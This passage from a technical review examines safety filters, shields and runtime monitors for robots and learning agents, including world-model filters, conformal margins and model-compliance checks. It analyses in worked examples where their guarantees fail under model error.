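Most statistical guarantees cover a fixed number of steps. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, obtain one for unlimited time from a finite number of samples. They assume that the designer knows the exact dynamics and the full range of possible disturbances, and that only the probabilities of those disturbances are unknown.

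These assumptions let us find a region that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of. Much like computing a hard shield from a transition graph, this requires no data, because it depends only on what can happen. Wu and colleagues prove that without such a region, harm is eventually certain, as it is for the robot that patrols the walkway forever.

The data are needed only for the journey to this region. Wu and colleagues search for a function that must grow at every step until the system arrives, using $M$ recorded disturbances. If the function has $m$ adjustable coefficients and

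$$M \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m\right),$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$, each step succeeds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. With 20 coefficients, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this takes about 46,000 samples. If the system needs at most ten steps to reach the region, it stays safe forever with probability at least 99%.

The confidence level accounts for the chance of unlucky samples, but not for errors in the dynamics or in the range of disturbances. On the sloping track, the barrier at 0.9 can keep the cart within the limit forever if the drift never exceeds 0.2. But if the drift can reach 0.3, the cart can pass the limit, however many samples the designer collected. The result therefore leaves most of the problem of model error unsolved for systems with learned dynamics.

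### Random noise is an easy test

Developers often test a filter's robustness by adding random noise. The tests of V-OCBF, a 2025 method for learning control barrier functions, add noise to the control action. This shows whether the filter can cope with an imprecise actuator, but the errors from a wrong model are usually systematic rather than random. A robot that is heavier than modeled responds too weakly to every command, and an unmodeled slope always pulls it in the same direction.

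Random noise can be much easier for the filter to handle than a constant error. If the cart's drift switches at random between 0.2 and −0.2 every tenth of a second, and the agent drives as fast as the filter allows, the cart stays near $x = 1$ with a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the drift switches every hundredth of a second, the standard deviation is only about 0.01. A constant drift of 0.2 moves the cart 0.1 past the limit, although the error at each moment is the same size in all three cases. A filter can therefore do well in a noise test and still fail on a slope, where the drift is constant.

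A better test changes the mass, friction or motor strength and holds the change for the whole run. *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* handles such errors by estimating hidden properties, such as mass distribution and friction, while the robot operates. Its shield then accounts for the remaining uncertainty when checking actions.

Tests on real machines are the most convincing because their errors do not come from a list the developer wrote. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) tested a safety filter on a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, as it learned in the real world. The filter started from an approximate model, measured how far the robot's behavior differed from it in ways that affected safety, and became more conservative in response. They report that the robot learned safely with minimal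 human intervention. This is good evidence that a reachability filter can adapt to real model error on a slow ground robot. The evidence is weaker for a fast or heavy machine, which may have no time to adapt before its first serious mistake.

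## How do monitors built on neural world models perform?

A safety filter for a cart or a drone can start from known physics and learn a correction. This doesn't work for a robot that pulls blocks out of a stack using only camera images, because its designer would need equations for the friction between the blocks and a way to read their exact positions from the pixels. Designers usually use a world model instead, which is a set of neural networks trained on recorded images and actions. It compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how actions change that state.

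A monitor can judge risk using the latent states of a neural world model. On a simple driving task with plentiful data, such a monitor did almost as well as one that had the true state and dynamics. On harder tasks, these monitors prevented only part of the harm, and the experiments do not show how much of the remaining harm came from errors in the world model.

### Simulating the agent inside the learned model

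Approximate model-based shielding runs the agent's policy inside the world model before each real action. In their 2024 experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli implemented it as follows:

1. The encoder turns the latest image and a memory of earlier ones into a latent state.
2. The dynamics model simulates 15 steps from there, starting with the proposed action and continuing with the agent's own policy. It does this 512 times.
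3. A cost predictor marks simulated steps that break the safety requirement. Another network, the safety critic, estimates the cost of violations after the last simulated step, which extends the check to about 30 steps.
4. If at most five of the 512 runs count as unsafe, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise, a backup policy chooses the action. The backup policy also learns inside the world model, with the sole aim of avoiding violations.

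Most shields for finite systems assume the agent will act as safely as possible after the proposed action, whereas this one assumes the agent will carry on as usual. It may therefore intervene while the agent can still easily avoid danger, but it does not check whether the backup policy can do so.

The result depends on several learned components, which can fail in different ways.

| Component | What can go wrong |
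|---|---|
| Encoder | The latent state omits a hazard that is visible in the image |
| Dynamics model | The simulated robot stops in time but the real one does not |
| Cost predictor | A simulated collision counts as safe |
| Safety critic | The shield misses danger just beyond the simulated steps |
| Backup policy | The replacement action is no safer than the rejected one |

The theorem on simulated runs covers only some of these errors. With the settings used here, it requires a one-step error of at most 0.0015 in every state, and Goodall and Belardinelli did not report testing this condition. It also requires about 1,300 runs per decision for 99% confidence at their stated tolerance. With 512 runs, the same calculation gives only 75% confidence.

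For camera input, the theory also assumes that the latent state keeps all the relevant information from past images. Training reduces the difference between the latent state the model predicts and the one the encoder produces from the next image, which does not ensure that this information is kept. If the encoder leaves out a small obstacle, the two states can match perfectly while the robot drives into the obstacle.

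The critic introduces another error because it estimates an average cost. One violation adds 10 points, and a run counts as unsafe at about 9.2 points. If a run ends in a state that leads to a single violation half the time, the critic should estimate about 5 points, so the run counts as safe. The shield also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which makes it more likely to underestimate danger.

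### Fewer violations than another learner

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The robot's only input was a 64-by-64-pixel camera image. They compared three versions of the shield with an unshielded agent that used the same kind of world model. The unshielded agent learned from a penalty that adapted to how often it broke the safety requirement.

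| Task | Training frames | Violations with shield | Violations with penalty only | Return with shield | Return with penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1 million | 9,354 to 13,937 | 24,996 | 17.3 to 18.2 | 19.2 |
| PointGoal2 | 1.5 million | 29,720 to 30,839 | 52,157 | 9.2 to 10.6 | 15.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 1 million | 11,423 to 14,500 | 28,639 | 5.9 to 8.9 | 11.2 |

The shielded agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations. In PointGoal1, they earned 5% to 10% less reward. The drop in reward was larger in PointGoal2, which has a bigger arena with more obstacles, and in CarGoal1, where the vehicle is harder to steer. The agents in PointGoal2 were still improving when training stopped, so slower learning may explain part of the drop there.

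Even the best result in PointGoal1 is about nine violations per 1,000 frames, the usual length of an episode. Even if the theorem's conditions held, it would allow a 10% risk of violation over each 30 steps. An agent that took this risk throughout an episode would violate the requirement at least once in about 97% of episodes.

These numbers measure the gain over another learning method, so they do not show how much safety is lost by using a learned model. Because Safety Gym is a simulator, researchers could measure that loss by running the same shield with exact simulations in place of the world model. *RECREG* made that kind of comparison for finite tasks, but the Safety Gym experiments did not.

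The reduction may also be partly due to safety penalties that Goodall and Belardinelli added to the shielded agent's training. They added the penalties because, in early trials, the agent kept heading through hazards toward the goal while the backup policy kept braking, so the two competed for control. They tested three kinds of penalty, one for each version of the shield, but did not test the penalties without a shield. In PointGoal1, the version with the simplest penalty also became unstable when they extended training to 10 million frames.

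### A comparison with the true state and dynamics

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, made the comparison that is missing from Safety Gym. Their latent safety filter applies Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to a world model. A classifier trained on labeled images gives each latent state $z$ a score $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure has already occurred. The filter then looks for a value function that satisfies

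$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right]\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state after action $a$. A negative value means that the robot is heading for failure whatever it does. Latent states have too many dimensions for an exact solution, so a neural network approximates $V$ by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

The test used a simulated car that moves at a constant speed and has to steer around a circular obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly on a grid. Nakamura and colleagues compared the latent filter with a filter that had the true state, dynamics and failure score. Both filters used the same learning method to approximate $V$.

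| Result | True state and dynamics | Camera images and world model |
|---|---|---|
| States wrongly classified as safe | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| States wrongly classified as unsafe | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Starts from which the backup policy stayed safe | 246 of 250 | 240 of 250 |

The exact solution can keep the car safe from all 250 starts. The latent filter's backup policy failed from ten, and the backup policy with the true dynamics failed from four. The extra loss from the world model is therefore about six starts, or 2.4%, which is small enough that variation between training runs could explain it. As a monitor, the latent filter missed fewer dangers but raised more false alarms.

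The conditions were favorable because the world model learned from 2,000 recorded runs with random steering in an arena two meters wide, and the failure labels came from the car's true positions. When Nakamura and colleagues used data without right turns, the filter became more conservative, classifying states as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right.

The value function also averages over possible next states, which can hide a chance of failure. This weakness could not show up with the car because the car's movements were not random. If an action leads to a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and to −1 with probability 0.1, the average is 0.8, so a filter that blocks only negative values would allow the action despite a 10% chance of it leading to certain failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention that a designer could use the worst of several sampled outcomes instead of the average.

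They also tested the filter on tasks with no known exact solution. In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking either over. Without a filter, it knocked one over in 36% of 50 trials. The latent filter reduced this to 20%, and the robot completed the task in all the other trials. In a recording of an unsafe attempt, the filter predicted the blocks' fall 14 steps before the classifier registered a failure.

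In one test, a real robot arm had to lift an open bag of candy without spilling any. A policy trained to lift the bag by its closed end spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in four with it, and most of the remaining spills were small. The filter did not hinder a well-trained policy, which spilled one piece of candy in 15 runs both with and without it. To train the world model, the researchers had to record 150 deliberate spills, which would be unacceptable if each failure injured someone.

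### Hazards missing from the training data

A world model trained without examples of a hazard can predict a physically impossible escape from it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on data in which the simulated car never entered a certain dangerous area. When they simulated a drive into that area, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions would allow the drive.

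Their remedy treats unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks, called an ensemble, learn to predict the next latent state from the same data. They tend to agree on familiar situations and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The filter measures the disagreement as

$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k),$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$, expressed as a probability distribution, and $H$ is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same range of outcomes, $u$ is zero, however wide that range is. If five networks each predict a different outcome with certainty, $u$ is about 1.6. The measure therefore responds to a lack of data and not to ordinary randomness.

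The filter counts a transition as a failure if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. It replaces the classifier's score with $\min\{\ell(z), \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and then calculates the value function as before. The robot therefore avoids actions that would later leave it with only unfamiliar options.

Seo and colleagues tested this on the car with 1,000 safe runs and no examples of the hazard. Judged against the exact solution, the filter correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states it caught to 43%. A filter that measured only how familiar the predicted state looked caught just 56%, because a predicted jump can be impossible and still end in a familiar state.

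This test helped the filter because almost everything missing from the data was also dangerous. In another test, with an obstacle in the center, the area outside the arena was unfamiliar but safe. Seo and colleagues used the car's true position during training to keep the filter from treating that area as a failure. A designer with only camera images would not have the true position.

They then simulated a robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, leaving the top block resting on the bottom one. The results cover 1,000 starting positions.

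| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and lack of data | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The latent filter that accounted for a lack of data had a third fewer failures than the ordinary latent filter, but it overrode the agent five times as often. The cruder measure, which does not separate a lack of data from ordinary randomness, prevented slightly more failures but left many more attempts unfinished. With the more selective measure, one attempt in five still failed. No filter in this test used the true state of the blocks, so the test did not measure how many of these failures a better model would prevent.

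### What the uncertainty threshold guarantees

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to choose a cutoff with a known error rate. For each held-out run, they found the level of disagreement that 95% of its transitions stayed below. They then set a single threshold high enough to exceed this level in 95% of the runs. The theory guarantees that, with probability at least 95%, a new run from the same source will have at least 95% of its transitions below the threshold.

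This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations, but not missed hazards. An ensemble that always reported zero disagreement would satisfy the guarantee without ever detecting an unfamiliar situation. The filter's ability to catch new hazards depends on the networks disagreeing about them, which the held-out data cannot test because they contain only familiar runs. Seo and colleagues say that the method gives no formal guarantee for the filter as a whole, and that the model can also be wrong in familiar situations.

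They also tested a rule that makes the robot stop and ask for help when even the backup policy's action leads to high disagreement. In a block-stacking game on a real arm, the robot kept working when the target block had a different color, but stopped when the images differed greatly from the training data. The rule works only if stopping is safe, as it usually is for an arm at a table but not for an aircraft.

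### Expanding the region where the model is reliable

The same idea can reduce harm while an agent learns. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, which trains a filter inside an ensemble model to avoid failures and states where the model is uncertain. The agent explores under this filter, and the data it collects improve the model and allow a less restrictive filter in the next round. The method receives positions and speeds directly, so it does not have to interpret images.

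At each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a single boundary and allows only those on one side. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the action is a force between −1 (left) and 1 (right). If the filter allows only forces of at least 0.5, it changes a proposed force of 0.2 to 0.5. A single boundary is easy to learn, but it can exclude safe actions. If a vehicle could avoid an obstacle by turning sharply left or sharply right, no single boundary could allow both turns and exclude driving straight ahead, even if the model were exact.

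Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on a cart that had to travel to the end of its track without dropping its pole, and on a simulated two-legged walker. On the cart task, each of ten training runs had at most one failure. On both tasks, they report at least 100 times fewer failures than with the other methods they tested, two of which were also designed for safety. Dyna-SAuR earned the most reward of the safe methods on the cart task and about as much as the best of them on the walker, but a method without safety measures earned more on both.

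The failure counts leave out the initial data, which the researchers collected without safety constraints. They used controllers that could already keep the systems upright, but took a random action at every second step. This produced 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, and each later round of training added 40,000. The other methods received the same number of steps before counting began, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show the total number of failures involved in training a safe agent from scratch.

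Eisele and colleagues also compared their model's predictions with the simulator's true outcomes on two grids of cart states, using 32 actions in each state. Wherever the ensemble was confident enough for the filter to rely on it, the average prediction was within 0.01 of the true next state. The model was also accurate in a much larger area that the filter still treated as uncertain, so some of the filter's caution was unnecessary. The check covers two slices of a four-dimensional problem and doesn't establish similar accuracy for the walker, where the region of confidence was also harder to expand.

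### Monitors for language-model agents

A monitor for an agent that operates software or follows household instructions can use a much simpler model. The household monitor by Wang and colleagues describes each state with a few facts and learns a Markov chain over these states from recorded runs. It then calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the current one.

Such a chain combines the environment's behavior with the agent's habits. In the earlier stove example, the data give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 23% for the stove coming on next. This is how often that particular agent turns on the stove in tasks like the recorded ones. If the developer replaces the language model or changes its instructions, the agent may behave differently in the same kitchen, in which case the interval no longer applies. An MDP of the kitchen would remain valid because it records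 what each action does, not how often the agent chooses it.

A PAC bound on the chain also depends on how the designer describes the situations. Suppose an agent sets a timer in half of its cooking tasks, and leaves the stove on too long in 2% of the tasks with a timer and 30% of those without one. If the description omits the timer, the chain estimates the risk of every task at 16%, the average. A monitor with a threshold of 20% then allows every task, including those with a true risk of 30%. More data would only narrow the interval around 16%.

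The recorded runs may also stop being representative once the monitor is in use. If it halts the agent before most violations, new records will contain few of them. If a designer retrained the chain on these records without marking the interventions, its risk estimate would fall, and the monitor would start allowing the behavior it had been preventing.

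## What if the model is wrong in a way its error bounds do not cover?

Every statistical guarantee for a learned model depends on assumptions about the data. If an assumption fails, more data can narrow the error bounds around a wrong value. Designers can compare the model with what happens during operation, keep several candidate models, or set error margins from past mistakes. Each defense has its own assumptions and can reveal a mistake too late to prevent harm.

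### Narrow intervals around the wrong value

Confidence intervals assume that the environment stays the same. Suppose the warehouse robot slid 1,000 times in 10,000 moves, so its slide probability lies between 0.094 and 0.106 with 95% confidence. Even at the upper end, continuing in lane 2 has a three-step risk of about 0.021, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.03 allows it. If an oil spill then doubles the slide probability to 0.2, the real risk rises to 0.072. New data correct the estimate slowly. After 1,000 moves on the oily floor, with 200 slides, the pooled estimate is only 0.109, and the monitor still allows the action.

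The state description also has to include everything that affects the risk. Leaving out a fact, such as the cooking timer in the household example, is most dangerous when the agent later works under conditions that differ from those in the data. Say a delivery robot's brakes fail in 0.1% of stops when cold and 5% when hot, but the model does not record their temperature. If the brakes were hot in 2% of 100,000 recorded stops, the designer can expect about 198 failures and an interval of 0.17% to 0.23% for the failure rate. A monitor with a 1% threshold then lets the robot take a long downhill route, where the brakes are nearly always hot and about 5% of stops fail.

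Wrong labels cause a similar error. If a bumper sensor registers 50 collisions in 10,000 passes along a shelf, the interval for the collision rate runs from 0.37% to 0.66%. But if the sensor detects only one collision in eight, the real rate is about 4%.

The usual intervals also require independent samples. For example, a floor might be wet one day in five, and the robot might slide with probability 0.1 on wet days and never on dry ones. A designer who records 2,000 moves on each of five days then has a 33% chance of seeing only dry days. In that case, treating the 10,000 moves as independent puts the slide probability below 0.0004. But the data contain only five observations of the weather, and five dry days are compatible with a floor that is wet on up to 45% of days.

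A minimum transition probability or a bound on disturbances is also an assumption, and finite data cannot confirm it.

### Checking the model during operation

A model-compliance monitor checks whether each observed transition fits the model, and switches to a backup policy when one does not. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such monitors from a model of the controller and its environment that engineers have proved never reaches an unsafe state. A theorem prover turns this model into arithmetic conditions that software can check in every control cycle. As long as the conditions hold, the safety proof applies to the real system's behavior.

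Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses a net inflow between −1 and 1 liter per second. Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10 liters and contains 8, and the controller acts every 4 seconds. ModelPlex provides three monitors.

| Monitor | What it checks | Condition in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified controller could have chosen the action | The inflow is at most 0.5 |
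| Prediction monitor | Whether the next state is safe even if the system deviates from the model by a stated amount | With a possible error of 0.1, the inflow is at most 0.4 |
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the latest change | The level rose by the inflow times the elapsed time, with some slack |

If a faulty valve adds 0.3 liters per second, the controller still chooses an inflow of 0.4 liters per second, which passes both advance checks, and the level rises to 10.8 liters. The model monitor detects the mismatch at the next measurement, after the tank has overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee safety only if the real deviation stays within the stated bound, and when it exceeds that bound, the backup policy can only limit the damage.

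Compliance checks work best for transitions that the model rules out. A single slide doesn't show that a slide probability of 0.1 is wrong. A designer could raise an alarm after 18 or more slides in a batch of 100 moves, which would cause a false alarm in about 1% of batches. If the probability had doubled to 0.2, the first batch would trigger the alarm 73% of the time, but the system could have made up to 100 moves at the higher risk by then.

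### Keeping several models until the data refute them

A designer who doubts any single model can use several. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own safety proof. The agent may take only actions that are safe under all remaining candidates. After each step, the algorithm discards every candidate that is inconsistent with what happened, which gradually gives the agent more actions to choose from.

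The system provably stays safe if one of the candidate models is accurate. An active version of the algorithm also favors actions whose outcomes would rule out a candidate. It eventually eliminates a wrong candidate if every state has an action that is safe under all candidates and distinguishes the wrong one from the accurate one.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on simulated cruise control, with an unknown factor multiplying the car's acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, it had no collisions, while an earlier method that relied on one model had 204.

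The result is much worse if no candidate is accurate. For example, a car approaches an obstacle at 80 kilometers per hour. One candidate assumes a dry road, where the car brakes at 8 meters per second squared and stops within 31 meters. The other assumes a wet road, where it brakes at 5 meters per second squared and stops within 49 meters. The monitor therefore starts braking 49 meters from the obstacle at the latest. But the road is icy, so the car brakes at only 2 meters per second squared and needs 123 meters to stop. The first measurements during braking show that both candidates are wrong, yet the car still hits the obstacle at about 62 kilometers per hour.

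The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining candidate, so once no candidates remain, it allows every action. A practical version would have to switch to a backup policy instead.

### Proving safety for a whole range of values

A short list of candidates cannot cover a quantity that varies continuously, such as the slope of a railway track. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes a model with unknown quantities and proves that the shield is safe whenever these lie within given bounds. During operation, noisy measurements tighten the bounds, and the shield becomes more permissive without a new proof.

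In one example, a train must stop before a certain point on a track of unknown slope. The expert supplies a limit $k$ on how much the slope's effect on acceleration, $f$, can change per meter. With $n$ measurements $\omega_i$ taken at positions $x_i$ and weighted equally, the upper bound at the current position $x$ is

$$f(x) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\omega_i + k\,|x-x_i|\big) + \frac{\sigma z_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n},$$

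where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise, and normally distributed noise exceeds $z_\varepsilon$ standard deviations with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ is one in 100 million, the last term is 0.56 for one measurement and 0.11 for 25. However, older measurements come from further back on the track, so including them increases the term with $k$.

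Each new bound uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability of failure the designer permits. Feng and colleagues prove that a run of any length is safe with probability at least one minus the budget, so a budget of 0.001 gives at least 99.9%.

The proof requires the agent to choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, because otherwise it could pick the favorable ones. If each reading gives an upper bound that is correct 95% of the time, and the agent keeps the lowest of 20 such bounds, that bound is too low 64% of the time. For a similar reason, the agent may not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

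In simulations, neither the adaptive shield nor a version with fixed bounds allowed any crashes. The table shows average returns after training, along with the average number of crashes during training for an agent without a shield.

| Task | Crashes, no shield | Return, no shield | Return, fixed bounds | Return, adaptive bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 111 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
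| Irregular tracks, precise sensor | 103 | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Smoother tracks, noisy sensor | 94 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 |
| Finding a bridge at night | 326 | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 987 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

Learning the bounds recovered most of the return lost with fixed bounds. But the simulated environments met the shield's assumptions, and the theorem covers only environments that do. One assumption is that measurement errors are independent and average out. If the train's sensor always reads 0.3 too low, the margin of 0.56 from a single measurement will usually cover the error. The margin of 0.11 from 25 measurements almost never will, so averaging makes the shield less safe.

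Feng and colleagues argue that their assumptions are at least easier to judge than those behind Gaussian processes, which they consider nearly impossible to validate by experiment. An engineer can check a limit on changes in slope against a survey of the track, but would find it much harder to tell whether a kernel describes the track correctly.

### Setting margins from past errors

Conformal prediction, which Seo and colleagues used to set their uncertainty threshold, does not require an accurate model. It sets a margin from a predictor's past errors. Suppose a robot predicts where pedestrians will walk, and its designer has recorded the largest prediction error in each of 99 runs. For 95% confidence, the margin is the 95th smallest of these errors. In general, with $N$ recorded errors and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the margin is the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest.

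The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the old and new runs would not change their joint probability. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 5% of the time. Independent runs from an unchanging source are exchangeable. The guarantee still holds if the predictor is poor, but the margin is wider.

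The designer's choice of calibration data determines what the guarantee covers. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates a filter on action sequences that led to spills. If the runs are exchangeable, the filter has at most an $\alpha$ chance of accepting a sequence that causes a spill. This limits missed dangers, whereas Seo and colleagues' threshold limits only false alarms.

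*Conformal Predictive Safety Filter for RL Controllers in Dynamic Environments* (Strawn, Ayanian and Lindemann, 2023) describes an early safety filter of this type. The filter predicted the paths of other moving agents seven steps ahead and steered a simulated robot around the predicted positions with a calibrated margin. With four other agents, collisions fell from 49 to 10 in 1,000 runs, and the average time to the goal rose from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds.

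The guarantee does not fully cover this experiment. Covering all 80 steps of a run with 99% confidence allows a failure probability of 0.000125 per step, which requires at least 7,999 calibration runs. Strawn and colleagues used 1,000, for which the formula gives an infinite margin. They also assumed that the robot does not influence the other agents, and checked this by comparing prediction errors at different distances between agents. The errors were similar except at the largest distances, where they had less data.

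### When the monitor changes the data

A working filter changes the situations a system encounters, so new runs may no longer be exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose a model predicts a car's position to within 0.1 meters in ordinary driving but is off by about 0.5 meters in emergency braking. If the car braked hard in 2% of the recorded steps, a margin that covers 95% of the recorded errors is at most 0.1 meters. That margin is too small whenever the filter responds to danger by braking hard.

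Other people can also react to the change. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) describes a car whose driving depends on the margin around a pedestrian. The right margin depends on how the pedestrian behaves, which in turn depends on how the car drives. Data on pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are therefore not exchangeable with data on pedestrians crossing in front of a car that accelerates.

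One method starts with a margin wide enough to be safe, such as two meters. After each batch of runs, it recalibrates the margin and adds an allowance for how much the pedestrian's path could change under the next plan. Each new plan then meets the safety limit, with a stated confidence in the calibration data. For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 600 runs per update. The designer must also know how strongly a pedestrian can react to a change in the car's plan. That reaction is hard to bound when the pedestrian is deciding whether to cross, because a slight change in the car's speed could reverse the decision.

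*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy can depart from a safe one. It controls the density ratio, which measures how much more likely the new policy makes a given behavior. If no run becomes more than three times as likely, a 1% risk of harm can rise to at most 3%. Over a long run, such a limit allows only small changes to each action, because making each of 50 actions 10% more likely makes the whole run 117 times as likely.

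Other recent methods leave the problem open. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its filter may switch to the backup policy at different times than it did during calibration, which would violate the exchangeability assumption. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), on adaptive cruise control, requires the filter to be fixed when calibrating over whole episodes. A designer who uses the resulting margin to change the filter needs new calibration data or another bound.

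### Guarantees that hold only on average

Adaptive conformal inference does not need exchangeability, because it adjusts the margin after every step. It uses the rule

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target error rate, and $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider margin. With a target of 5%, a single error lowers $\alpha_t$ by as much as 19 correct steps raise it.

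After $T$ steps, the average error rate differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1, 1-\alpha_1)+\lambda}{\lambda T},$$

however the environment changes. If $\alpha$, $\alpha_1$ and $\lambda$ are all 0.05, the rate over 1,000 steps lies between 3% and 7%. Over the first 100 steps, the bound allows errors up to 25% of the time.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this rule to a learned Hamilton-Jacobi filter. After each action, the filter compares its safety estimate with a new estimate based on the next observation. If earlier estimates were too optimistic, it switches to the backup policy sooner. In two simulated driving tasks, this filter had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar situations.

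Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee. The average error rate can be low even if several errors occur in a row just before a crash. The rule also compares one learned estimate with another, so if the networks miss a hazard, the car can drive into it without the filter recording an error. The method also does not certify that the backup policy is safe.

### Finding the mistake too late

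As with the overflowing tank and the icy road, a monitor can detect an unexpected change only from its effects, and by then the last safe action may no longer be available. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes monitors that detect a model violation as early as possible. Even with these monitors, recovery depends on the backup policy acting at the start of the violation.

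A compliance monitor has to find the mismatch between the model and the environment before the system enters a state from which no action can prevent harm. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) calls such states irrecoverable. A designer with a wrong model may misjudge where they begin.

Testing the system early can help. If the car on the icy road brakes for half a second when it is 150 meters from the obstacle, it travels about 11 meters during the test and still has more than the 123 meters it needs to stop. The active version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm encourages such tests but does not ensure that they happen early enough.

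An early test is useful only if the error has detectable effects before it causes harm. For example, weak brakes reduce the car's deceleration, which a test can detect well before a collision. But if the robot's probability of falling off the walkway rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and nothing else about how it moves changes, a test can't detect the error until the robot falls.

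### Can a filter do without a dynamics model?

A designer worried about these model errors might prefer a filter that learns directly from experience which actions are safe. Sue and colleagues build such a filter with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value of each action. Training rewards staying out of unsafe states and heavily penalizes entering one. The filter replaces any action whose estimated value is at or below a threshold.

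This filter provably keeps the system safe if the learned values are exactly right and the threshold is zero. With approximate values, the guarantee no longer holds, and the designer has to tune the threshold. For a simulated car, a search over settings led to a threshold of 67.38, and the filter then had a 100% safety rate in tests of 100 episodes.

This approach needs no explicit model, but it still relies on the training environment matching the real one. The learned values reflect how the environment responded during training, so an oil spill or a heavier load can make them wrong too. For a test on a real soft robotic limb, Sue and colleagues learned the values in simulation, so the filter still depended on a model of the limb.

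In *Safety Filters for Black-Box Dynamical Systems by Learning Discriminating Hyperplanes*, Lavanakul, Choi and colleagues (2024) learn a boundary between safe and unsafe inputs for each state. They do not need the equations of motion, but they assume that the input affects the state's rate of change linearly and that they can sample the system's behavior. One version tries many inputs from many states and records which inputs take the system out of a safe set. Someone must already have verified that the system can stay inside this set, which usually requires knowing the dynamics. Another version uses reinforcement learning and does not need the set.

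Doing without a model also removes a defense, because a compliance monitor then has no predicted state to compare with the next observation. The filter can still track changes in its own safety estimates, as in the work of Huriot and colleagues, but it may miss a hazard that those estimates leave out.
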